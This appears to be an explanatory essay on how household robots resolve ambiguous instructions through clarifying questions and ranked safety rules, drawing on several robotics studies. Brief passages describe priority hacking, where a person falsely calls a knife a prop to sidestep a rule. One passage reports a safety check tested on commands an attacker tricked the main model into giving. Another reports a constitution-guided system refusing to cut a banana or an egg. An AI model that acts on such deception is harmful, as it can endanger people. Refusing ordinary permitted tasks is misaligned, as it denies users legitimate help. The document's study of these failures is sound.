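The G3 robot and the campus system follow a formula written by their designers, but a robot can also learn when and what to ask. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ask-to-Act, a task set in a simulated home. Someone asks for "the cup" when there are several, and the robot has to explore to find the cups, work out which one the person wants, and deliver it. At each step, it can use one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, or ask a yes-or-no question about an object's appearance, location or size.

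Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small vision-language model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns to favor those that earn reward. The robot earned reward for finishing the task, for completing useful steps and for asking questions that narrowed down the cups. It lost some reward for each question beyond the minimum the task required, and a little for every step. A language model that was given the right cup had worked out in advance which questions would help. For example, if all the cups are on one table and the person has just said that the cup isn't red, "Is it the blue one?" earns reward and "Is it on the table?" doesn't.

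Rewarding the robot for good questions raised its success rate in new scenes from 34.9% to 89.8%. In both cases, it also earned rewards for finishing the task and for finding, picking up and placing the right cup. When it earned reward only for finishing the task, it never succeeded.

In the table, the new tasks require more questions than the training tasks. The ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the number needed.

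| Robot's model and information | New scenes: success | Ratio | New tasks: success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a full written description of the home and worked examples | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, with worked examples and written descriptions of only what it has found | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, with camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Small model, trained to imitate successful runs | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
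| Small model, trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o did very well when it could read where everything was, and much worse when it had to explore to find the cups before it could ask good questions about them. So its main difficulty was probably finding and keeping track of the cups, more than thinking of questions.

The trained robot asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed, despite the penalty. The unnecessary questions were unevenly spread across runs. A second score gives a successful run 1 point if the robot asked exactly the questions it needed, and half a point or less otherwise. In new scenes, this score averaged 0.632 over all runs, which is possible only if at least two in five successful runs had no unnecessary questions, so the high ratio must come from other runs with a great many. On the new tasks, the score was 0.324,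 almost the same as GPT-4o's when it had to explore (0.322), so the trained robot's higher success there came with extra questions.

When Ramrakhya and colleagues retrained the robot and allowed it more questions, up to four above the minimum, it asked more and succeeded more often. A developer could therefore let owners choose between a robot that asks a lot of questions and one that makes more mistakes. In these tests, however, a program answered the questions. It knew which cup was right and, unlike a person, could not get tired of answering.

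### Getting the answer to the arm

Ask-to-Act's robot chooses among skills that always work in the simulator. A real robot also has to turn the clarified instruction into movement, and it can lose information from the user's answer in the process. *Ask-to-Clarify*, which uses dialogue to resolve an ambiguous instruction before moving a real robot arm, shows how to prevent this.

The system has a planner that talks and a separate network that moves the arm. Its developers first trained the planner on 1,150 synthetic dialogues, each with an ambiguous instruction, up to three questions and answers, and a final clear instruction. The planner learned to output a marker showing whether an instruction is ambiguous. If it is, the arm stays still while the robot asks questions. Once the instruction is clear, the planner checks whether the object is there and outputs a second marker, either to let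 the arm move or to refuse the task.

The developers then trained the arm on 410 demonstrations without changing the planner. When they let movement training change even part of the planner, the planner could no longer hold a dialogue and the robot failed every task.

For clarification to help, the answer must also change how the robot moves. *Ask-to-Clarify* reports that another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, represented the instructions for an apple, an orange and a peach almost identically, with similarities above 98%. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 20.5% of its tasks, even though its instructions were clear from the start. *Ask-to-Clarify*'s own system adds a small network that adjusts the instruction's representation according to what the robot sees. When the developers replaced this network with a simple average, the robot failed every time.

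In 220 attempts at 11 tasks, including putting fruit on a plate and pouring water from a cup of a particular color, the system succeeded 82.7% of the time from ambiguous instructions. π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 79.1% of the time with clear ones. The difference is about eight attempts, which suggests that talking first lowered the robot's success rate little or not at all. When a much larger planner held the dialogue and passed a clear instruction to π0, the success rate was 78.2%, so the same system doesn't have to both hold the dialogue and control the robot. The dialogues covered the same types of task as the tests, so it is unclear how well the robot would ask questions about other types.

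### Facts that only the user has

A robot that knew the position of every object in a house would still lack some of the information it needs. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gave a GPT-4o planner the position of every object in several simulated buildings, then gave it ten ambiguous instructions. The planner could search its records and ask questions. In one condition, a person answered the questions. In the other, every question received this reply: "Do not ask follow-up questions. Make reasonable assumptions and continue planning."

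| Instruction, in brief | What the planner couldn't look up | Fixed reply | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the coffee cups back where they were | Where they came from | Failed | Succeeded |
| Bring the new juice we bought yesterday | Which juice is new | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Bring the vase Anna gave me to my bedroom | Which vase, and whose bedroom is whose | Failed | Succeeded |
| Bring the book I was reading to my room | Which book, and which room | Failed | Succeeded |
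| Clean up the dining room desk | Where the things should go | Failed | Succeeded |
| Bring the thing that broke while cooking | What broke | Failed | Succeeded |
| Put the shoes back in their original place | Where they came from | Failed | Succeeded |
| Swap a pillow in John's room for one in mine | Which rooms, and which pillow he dislikes | Failed | Failed |
| Put the plates back where they were | Where they came from | Failed | Failed |
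| Tidy the living room desk | Where the things should go | Failed | Succeeded |

With the fixed reply, the planner produced eight plans that could all be carried out, but seven led to the wrong result. This failure makes ambiguous instructions dangerous, because a program that checked whether each step was possible would have accepted all seven.

Most of the missing facts concern the past or who owns what. The planner already had a complete record of the house's current state, so a camera could not have supplied them. Whether only the user could supply a fact also depends on what the robot remembers. A robot that had seen someone move the coffee cups could have remembered where they came from, but somebody would have had to tell it which pillow John dislikes.

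The two tidying tasks are different because users may disagree about what counts as tidy. Nam and colleagues counted the living room desk as tidy only if its mugs and books were in a wall cabinet. Someone else might be just as pleased to find the mugs in the kitchen, so the fixed reply's score of one in ten may exaggerate how often the guesses would have bothered a real user. The sample is also tiny, and because the study recruited no participants, the answers came from people who presumably knew what the test required.

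The replies show the value of letting people answer in their own words. When the planner asked whether a kitchen drawer or a vegetable basket had broken, the person said it was the oven. When it asked which of two closets the shoes belonged in, the person said a bookshelf. The planner used both answers even though neither was among its options, whereas a robot that accepted only its own suggestions would have failed.

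A reply can correct a robot's mistake without giving it enough information to act on, as happened in the pillow task. The planner had mistaken a playroom for John's room and reported that the room had no pillows. The person replied that John's room was a bedroom and told the planner to move the pillow, but didn't say which bedroom or which pillow. After a reply, the robot has to check whether its uncertainty has gone down, and ask again if it hasn't.

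### When the answer is wrong

After getting an answer, a robot can either rule out every candidate that doesn't fit or keep those candidates and lower their probabilities. Ruling them out is simpler, but one wrong answer then removes the right mug for good.

Suppose each answer is right 95% of the time and the four mugs are equally likely. If the person says she wants a red one, a robot that keeps probabilities gives the two red mugs a combined 95% and the two blue ones 5%. If she then says it's small, the small red mug has a probability of about 90%, since both answers have to be right. That is enough for fetching a mug, but a long series of questions can leave more doubt than the robot accounts for. If she later says "no, the blue one", the robot can still consider the blue mugs. A robot that had ruled them out would have to start again or report that no such mug exists.

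There is little evidence on how well current robots recover from incorrect answers. Terashima and colleagues tested one question at a time and left this recovery to future work. The simulated user in Ask-to-Act answered from complete knowledge of the scene. The G3 robot adds each answer as evidence, which is the right basis for recovery.

If the robot says "I'll bring the small red mug" before it moves, and the person is listening, she can also correct an error in her own answer.

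### The burden on the user

A person who has to answer five questions to get a cup of tea might prefer to fetch it herself. None of these experiments followed people through days of interruptions, so they can't show how many questions users would tolerate. The crowdworkers preferred short questions about one attribute, which is some evidence that effort matters, but they were judging individual questions and weren't being interrupted during another task.

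A robot can ask fewer questions by remembering the answers. Three of the ten instructions in Nam and colleagues' test depended on which room was the speaker's, and a home robot should need to ask that only once. But it should not permanently store the answer to which book is meant by "the book I was reading yesterday", because that answer will be out of date within days and the robot will eventually bring the wrong book.

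Another way is to combine questions. The planner asked about the vase and the bedroom in a single turn, and the person answered both. However, a longer question is easier to misread. In the pillow task, the planner's question also described bedroom 7 as the user's own room, but in two other tasks the user's bedroom was number 8. If the same person was meant to be speaking in all three tasks, the question contained two mistakes and the reply corrected only one.

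That may be an example of a more general problem: people approve things without reading them properly. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that a person wants the white mug and asks, "Shall I bring the white one?" Half the time she answers correctly, and the other half she says yes without listening. After a yes, the probability that she wants the white mug is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 82%. A robot that takes her answer at face value will set the probability at 100%. If she always says yes, her answer provides no information and the question interrupts her without any benefit.

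Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to answer without thinking. "The white one or the blue one?" is harder, since "yes" doesn't make sense as a reply. The person can still name whichever option she heard last, so the robot might vary the order. It might also save questions for the cases that matter, because a person who is asked to approve every trivial step will get used to saying yes.

An automatic yes is most dangerous when it cancels an instruction the user gave on purpose. Nam and colleagues also gave their planner instructions it couldn't carry out. In one, the user wanted a book taken to another floor and told the robot not to use the stairs, because the baby was on them. The planner found no other route, so it replied that the only path used the stairs, which she had asked it to avoid, and asked whether she would like to proceed. It was right to stop, but its question didn't mention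 the baby. A user who was thinking about the book and said yes would have sent the robot up the stairs with the baby still on them.

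## Rules that outrank an instruction

A standing rule applies to every task without anyone repeating it. A standing rule against taking the stairs while a child is on them would have protected the baby even if the user had said yes without thinking.

Standing rules supply limits that the operator leaves unsaid. A person who says "bring me the mug" doesn't have to add "and don't reach over a lit burner" if the robot already follows that rule. Standing rules also determine which demand takes priority when the robot can't satisfy two at once, but only if the rules are ranked. For example, "do what she asks" and "keep hot drinks away from children" are usually compatible, but they conflict if she asks for tea while a toddler is sitting in the hallway.

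### A robot stuck between two rules

The best-known ranking of rules for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story *Runaround*, in which every robot follows three laws. It may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. And it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Five hours later he hasn't come back, and Donovan's map shows him circling the selenium pool.

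Powell explains that the laws act in a robot's brain as forces of varying strength. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone straight to the selenium pool, because obeying an order outranks self-protection. But Speedy was expensive, so his makers had strengthened the Third Law, which covers self-protection, and Donovan's order was weak. Donovan recalls telling Speedy that they needed some selenium, where he could get it, and to go and get it. He added no urgency because the errand was "pure routine". Gas near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches, until his drive to protect himself exactly balances his drive to obey.

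Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with strength 2 and the danger pushes him back with strength 6/r, where r is his distance from the pool. The two forces balance when 2 = 6/r, so he stalls at r = 3. If he is farther away, the order is stronger and draws him in, and if he is closer, the danger is stronger and drives him out.

| Situation | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Where he stalls |
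|---|---|---|---|
| The order as given | 2 | 6/r | r = 3 |
| An order half as strong | 1 | 6/r | r = 6 |
| The same order, twice the danger | 2 | 12/r | r = 6 |
| A very urgent order | 20 | 6/r | r = 0.3 |
| Orders always outrank danger | Any | Ignored | Nowhere; he goes all the way in |

The engineers try to increase the danger by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy backs away. When the gas clears, he returns to his circle. Powell realizes that changing either force only moves the point of balance.

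A strict ranking removes the stall, but it sends the robot into the corrosive gas for any order, however trivial. Weighing doesn't have to cause a stall, though. Speedy gets stuck because he balances the two forces at every step. If he compared whole trips, he might value the selenium at 10 and the damage from a quick dash at 4, for a total of 6. Staying at the base would be worth 0. Circling for hours would be worth less than 0, since the gas would damage him and he would bring nothing back, so he would never choose it. He would make the dash or, if the gas were harmful enough, stay at the base and report the problem.

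Powell finally walks out into the sunlight, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to the shade. So in the story the First Law is effectively strict, while Speedy weighs the lower two against each other.

Donovan's short order also left out information that Speedy needed to apply the laws. Without selenium the two men would die, and if Donovan had told Speedy so, the First Law should have applied from the start. He had also sent Speedy to the nearest of three known pools, though any of them would have done. At the end of the story he sends Speedy to a different pool, with orders to get selenium "at all cost", and Speedy is back in 42 minutes. Donovan changed both the wording and the pool, so this doesn't show that the urgency made the difference. A safer pool could have removed the conflict without any change to the ranking.

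### Ranked rules for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking of rules that the company nuTonomy used in real self-driving cars. Like the sensible version of Speedy, it compares whole outcomes.

Each rule scores an outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The choice of score matters most when the car can't comply. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has already sped gains nothing by slowing down. If the rule instead counts the seconds spent above the limit, slowing down to the limit keeps the score from rising further. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

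A rulebook is a set of these rules with a ranking. Writing r(x) for the score of outcome x under rule r, x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

A self-driving car can prefer an outcome that does worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the rules are ranked in a single order, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. For example, a car that can't stop before an obstacle will cross a double line to avoid it, because avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane.

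A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane. A self-driving car could squeeze past within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. If neither lane-keeping nor clearance outranks the other, the rulebook ranks both moves above staying stuck but doesn't rank one above the other. Censi and colleagues treat this as useful freedom for the car's developer. A developer who prefers one move can add the missing priority.

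Developers may weigh rules in a rulebook against each other only if the rules have equal rank. For example, a developer may add the scores for a late lane change and a sharp turn, with a weight on each, but may not include the score for hitting someone, which belongs to a higher-ranked rule, so no amount of comfort can make up for an injury.

This protection has drawbacks. In one simulated test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle there at a higher speed, because under a strict ranking a small difference in blame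 outweighs any difference in speed.

Strict rules can also prevent a robot from doing anything. If a household robot's top rule is to minimize the chance of hurting someone, it will always stay on its dock rather than fetch a mug, because every trip carries some risk. A threshold solves this. In the overtaking test, the clearance rule's score is max(0, C₀ − d), where d is the distance to the parked car and C₀ is the distance considered sufficient. With a similar rule and a threshold of 20 centimetres, a robot carrying tea past a laptop would score zero at both 25 and 60 centimetres, so it could follow a lower-ranked rule and take the shorter route.

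nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They considered every priority below human safety open to debate and thought that regulators, after public discussion, should settle the ones that affect safety and liability. Kitchens don't have a highway code, so a home robot's rules have to come from somewhere else.

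### Rules in ordinary language

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind generate rules that outrank a robot's instructions, starting with an ordinary photo of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the photo to match. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers merge thousands of these rules into a constitution, a plain-language list that they place at the start of a model's prompt.

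A model also amended the rules by inventing situations in which following a rule would be wrong, then rewriting the rule to cover them. For example, a robot that obeyed Asimov's First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires it to minimize harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's judgment of an instruction matches people's. Given a scene and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, the model judges whether the instruction breaks its constitution. A model without a constitution judges whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

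| Constitution | Rules | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 3 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 2 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Generated from science fiction, amended twice | 32 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| Generated from images, amended ten times | 128 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the last row. In normal use, the constitution in that row improved agreement by only about four points over having no rules, and some of that gain may come from the difference in how the question was worded. They acknowledge that "undesirable" is more ambiguous than "breaks the constitution", which puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

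The reversed test shows how much of the guidance is in the text of the rules. The two-rule "Good Person" constitution did best in normal use, but its score fell by 27.5 points when the model's idea of goodness was reversed. The longest constitution lost less than seven points. A short rule, like a short instruction, works only if the reader can supply what it leaves out. A model can follow a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness.

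At about 300,000 characters, the 128-rule constitution is too long for most people to check, and it slows the model down. Amendments don't always help, either. After ten rounds of them, the average score for Asimov's laws over the two tests fell from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate safety module that checks each command before it reaches the robot's body. They tested it on seven driving situations, assuming that an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command. Several constitutions caught all seven commands, but so did a second model with no constitution when it was prompted to reason step by step and warned about tricks. Seven cases is a very small sample, and the results support having a second check more than they support any particular set of rules.

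### Seeing that a rule applies

A clear rule can still fail because the robot doesn't recognize that it applies. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the ASIMOV benchmark, gave models explicit limits for a particular robot. One robot could lift at most 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both. The model then had to point to the objects in a picture that met these limits.

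The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They included the leading models of September 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 92.3% when naming the most likely injury in a written scenario. So they were good at identifying danger in text, but often couldn't connect a stated limit to the objects in a photo, which doesn't show, for example, how much a box weighs.

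The failure rates don't measure how often a robot would break its rules at home, because every picture contained something forbidden and the researchers designed the scenes to be difficult. More reasoning before the answer and training on examples of reasoning about the robot's limits both reduced the errors. Still, a planner with the rule "never lift more than 20 kilograms" in its prompt may not obey it reliably. A force sensor in the arm could enforce that rule without relying on language.

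Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July together with Gemini Robotics 2. It measures how a planner manages safety and resolves uncertainty, which includes refusing unsafe actions and asking a person for clarification when needed, according to the newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained*. This makes it much more relevant to ambiguous instructions than the task of pointing at heavy boxes.

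Even a good result would leave open which rules a particular robot should have. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are nearby, but a hospital may need robots to work right next to them.

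### Ranking people instead of rules

The rankings so far depend on what a rule protects. Language models also use an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by who gave them. The developer's instructions usually outrank the user's. In a home, the manufacturer might come first, then the owner, then a guest. If the owner has told the robot to leave her father's mug on the shelf and a guest asks for it, the robot should leave it there under this hierarchy.

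*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which current models performed significantly worse when levels of a hierarchy conflicted. It also describes a conflict that a hierarchy can't settle, because both instructions come from the same person and have the same rank. A user tells an assistant to summarize her emails without naming any senders, then asks who sent one of them. She may be making an exception, or she may have forgotten the rule. Similarly, a woman might tell her home robot in the morning to stay out of the study, then in the afternoon to bring a mug there. The later instruction probably takes priority if she is alone, but if she might be on a call, the robot should check first.

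A model's learned priorities may not form a ranking. Tang and colleagues draw them as a graph, with an arrow from each instruction or value to the ones it beats, and the arrows can form a loop. Suppose a planner puts keeping quiet ahead of vacuuming up spilled rice, vacuuming ahead of fetching a mug, and fetching the mug ahead of keeping quiet. Each option loses to another, so the result may depend on which two the planner compares first. A rulebook can't contain such a loop. If three rules each rank at least as high as the next, and the third ranks at least as high as the first, the definition of a rulebook makes them equal. The developer can then see that she has to choose weights for them.

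Which rule outranks another can also change with the context, and attackers can exploit this. Tang and colleagues call it priority hacking. Someone might tell a robot that a kitchen knife is a rubber prop, so that the rule about pointing knives at people no longer seems to apply. Tang and colleagues propose that the model check such claims against a trusted outside source. A robot can sometimes check with its own camera, but not always. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot that believes it is delivering a cake when the package holds a bomb. No constitution could help the robot if it had no trustworthy evidence about the contents.

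### A new instruction in the middle of a task

A conflict can also arise because a person thinks of something else while the robot is working. If it is washing up and she says "wipe the table too", it has to decide whether to do that now, later or on the way. Many planners simply write a new plan, which may drop or reorder steps that nobody asked to change. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, published in October, limit what the language model can change:

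1. The model checks that the new instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills and gives a definite location. If it doesn't, the robot asks, and offers a few options.
2. If the instruction is urgent, the robot interrupts its task. One example is "Grandpa slipped in the bathroom - go check on him now!"
3. Otherwise, the system splits the instruction into steps and looks for a planned visit to the right room.
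4. The model checks whether a new step conflicts with anything the robot will do on that visit. If not, it chooses the best point to insert the step.
5. If no visit is suitable, the new task goes into a queue.

The old steps always stay in the same order. Each skill also has a rule about when the robot may stop. It can stop walking at any time. While swapping the items on two plates, it may stop only after putting an item down. It may not stop at all while hanging a roll of tape on a rack, because it could drop the tape.

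Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA on 120 written household situations. The right response was to add the new task to a planned visit in 40 of them, to queue it in 47, to ask in 21 and to interrupt in 12. With a model of eight billion parameters, CIRRA chose correctly 74.2% of the time, against 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the plan. Some of those methods were at a disadvantage, because their plans were flat lists that couldn't always express adding a task to an existing visit. A fairer comparison may be with the same model simply choosing one of the four responses:

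| Model size | CIRRA | Model chooses directly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 65.8% | 43.3% |
| 8 billion | 74.2% | 59.2% |
| 32 billion | 91.6% | 87.5% |

CIRRA's lead shrinks from 22.5 points to about 4 as the model grows. CIRRA also produces a complete schedule, which the direct method doesn't, an advantage not reflected in these scores. Most of its mistakes came from misreading the new instruction. When the researchers supplied the correct reading, CIRRA chose correctly every time. This result is less impressive because the researchers labeled the situations using the same principles they had built into the system.

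Some of those labels show that urgency and ambiguity are separate issues. The right response to "Bring me my mug" is to ask, while the right response to "Quick, I need my medicine right now!" is to interrupt the current task. Interrupting settles when the robot should go, but not which bottle to bring if there are two in the cabinet. "The kitchen recycling goes out too" is also labeled ambiguous, because "out" isn't the name of a room. Most people would know where the recycling goes, so a robot that followed this label would ask a needless question every week.

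On a real humanoid robot working at two tables, CIRRA made the right decision in 95.6% of 125 trials and always interrupted at the right moment. The other methods did so at most 51.6% of the time, but they did not account for the rules about interruptions. The trials included neither failed grasps nor clarifying questions.

The interruption rules have the same weakness as other strict rules. Zhang and colleagues define an uninterruptible skill as one that must finish before any new instruction takes effect, so the robot would hang up its roll of tape before checking on Grandpa. A ranking that put helping an injured person above not dropping the tape would avoid this. CIRRA's policy of keeping every old step also works better for additions than for corrections. Someone who asks for the white mug and then says "actually, the blue one" wants the robot to drop a step, and none of the four responses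 does that.

### Where rankings run out

Ranking rules above instructions can't help the robot choose between a white mug and a blue one when both are clean, safe and allowed. If four permitted mugs are equally likely to be the one the user wants, the goal entropy is 2 bits both before and after the robot consults its rules. A developer could add a rule such as "when in doubt, bring the white one", but the robot would then make the same guess every time without knowing any more about what the user wants. Rules can help indirectly if they require the robot to ask. One of the rules that Sermanet and colleagues generated is to seek clarification when instructions are unclear, but the robot still has to notice that they are unclear.

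Rules in ordinary language can be as ambiguous as instructions. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, though the rule's author presumably had glasses and vases in mind. The system also objected to cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. The researchers don't count the egg case as a failure, since people also disagree about whether an egg is alive.

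Courts face this problem whenever they decide what the words of a law cover. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies legal interpretation to AI and cites legal works such as *Reading Law* (2012). A robot given a household rule against giving hot drinks to children similarly has to decide whether lukewarm cocoa is hot, whether a fifteen-year-old is a child, and whether putting a mug on a low table counts as giving it to the toddler beside it.

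The same rules may also affect different models differently. On the part of ASIMOV based on hospital injury reports, Asimov's Three Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. This is weak evidence because the test had only 163 human labels, and each change amounts to a few answers.

Asking is harder when the unclear words are in a rule. The person who said "the mug" is usually nearby, but the person who wrote the rule about hot drinks may work for the manufacturer. The robot could ask the user what the rule means, but the rule restricts her request, so she may choose whichever reading gets her the tea. It seems reasonable for the robot to follow the stricter reading until someone with authority over the rule decides, at least when a mistake could hurt someone. In the banana case, nobody is at risk, so the robot should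 use common sense.

That division depends on the model's judgment, which the rules were partly meant to replace. Sermanet and colleagues accept this and argue that a constitution works only together with common sense, because no set of rules can cover every case. Making the rules more detailed leaves less to judgment but adds more rules that can conflict. The researchers try to avoid conflicts when they merge rules, and they leave finding and resolving the remaining ones to future work.

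### One instruction from start to finish

A woman in her study calls to the robot in the kitchen, "Bring me the mug." The robot sees a mug of hot tea on the counter, a blue mug and a white mug on the rack, and her late father's mug on a shelf. From her habits, it estimates a 40% chance that she means the tea, 30% the blue mug, 20% the white one and 10% her father's. Her two-year-old is playing in the hallway, which is the only way to the study. The household's standing rules are that the robot never carries a hot drink past a child and that her father's mug stays on the shelf.

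The rules exclude some readings of the instruction. The robot may not bring the tea while the child is in the hallway, and it may not bring her father's mug at all. That leaves the blue mug and the white one.

Rescaling the probabilities at this point would be a mistake, because the rules limit what the robot may do but don't change what she meant. If a wrong mug has a loss of 2 and a question has a loss of 1, a robot that rescaled 30% and 20% to 60% and 40% would calculate an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for bringing the blue mug, and would bring it without asking. But the chance that she wants the blue mug is still only 30%, so the true expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and asking is better.

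**The robot should ask a question when the remaining readings call for different actions.** Here, it would have to choose between the blue mug and the white one, which matters unless she would be happy with either. Even then, the robot doesn't know whether she wants a clean mug or her tea, which it could bring later. When it asks, it should say what is in the way: "I can't bring your tea while Ella is in the hallway. Should I bring it later, or would you like the blue mug or the white one now?"

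If she replies "just bring the tea", the rule still holds and the robot waits. But she doesn't need the authority to cancel the rule, because she can change the situation that triggered it. If she calls Ella into another room, the rule no longer applies and the robot can set off.

**The robot takes a safe default if nobody answers.** If she doesn't reply, perhaps because she is on a call, the robot asks once more after a minute. If she still doesn't reply, it leaves all four mugs where they are, stays out of the hallway and messages her that it is waiting for an answer. It doesn't pour the tea away to free up the mug, because it couldn't undo that. When Ella leaves the hallway, the robot may carry the tea again, but a 40% chance is still too low to act on. The expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it should ask again.

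Waiting is a safe default here because the only harm is that the tea gets cold. If she had asked the robot to "deal with the pan" and the pan was full of oil on a lit burner, doing nothing could start a fire. In that case, the robot should turn off the burner and wait. Someone has to choose that default in advance, because the robot will need it when nobody is there to ask.
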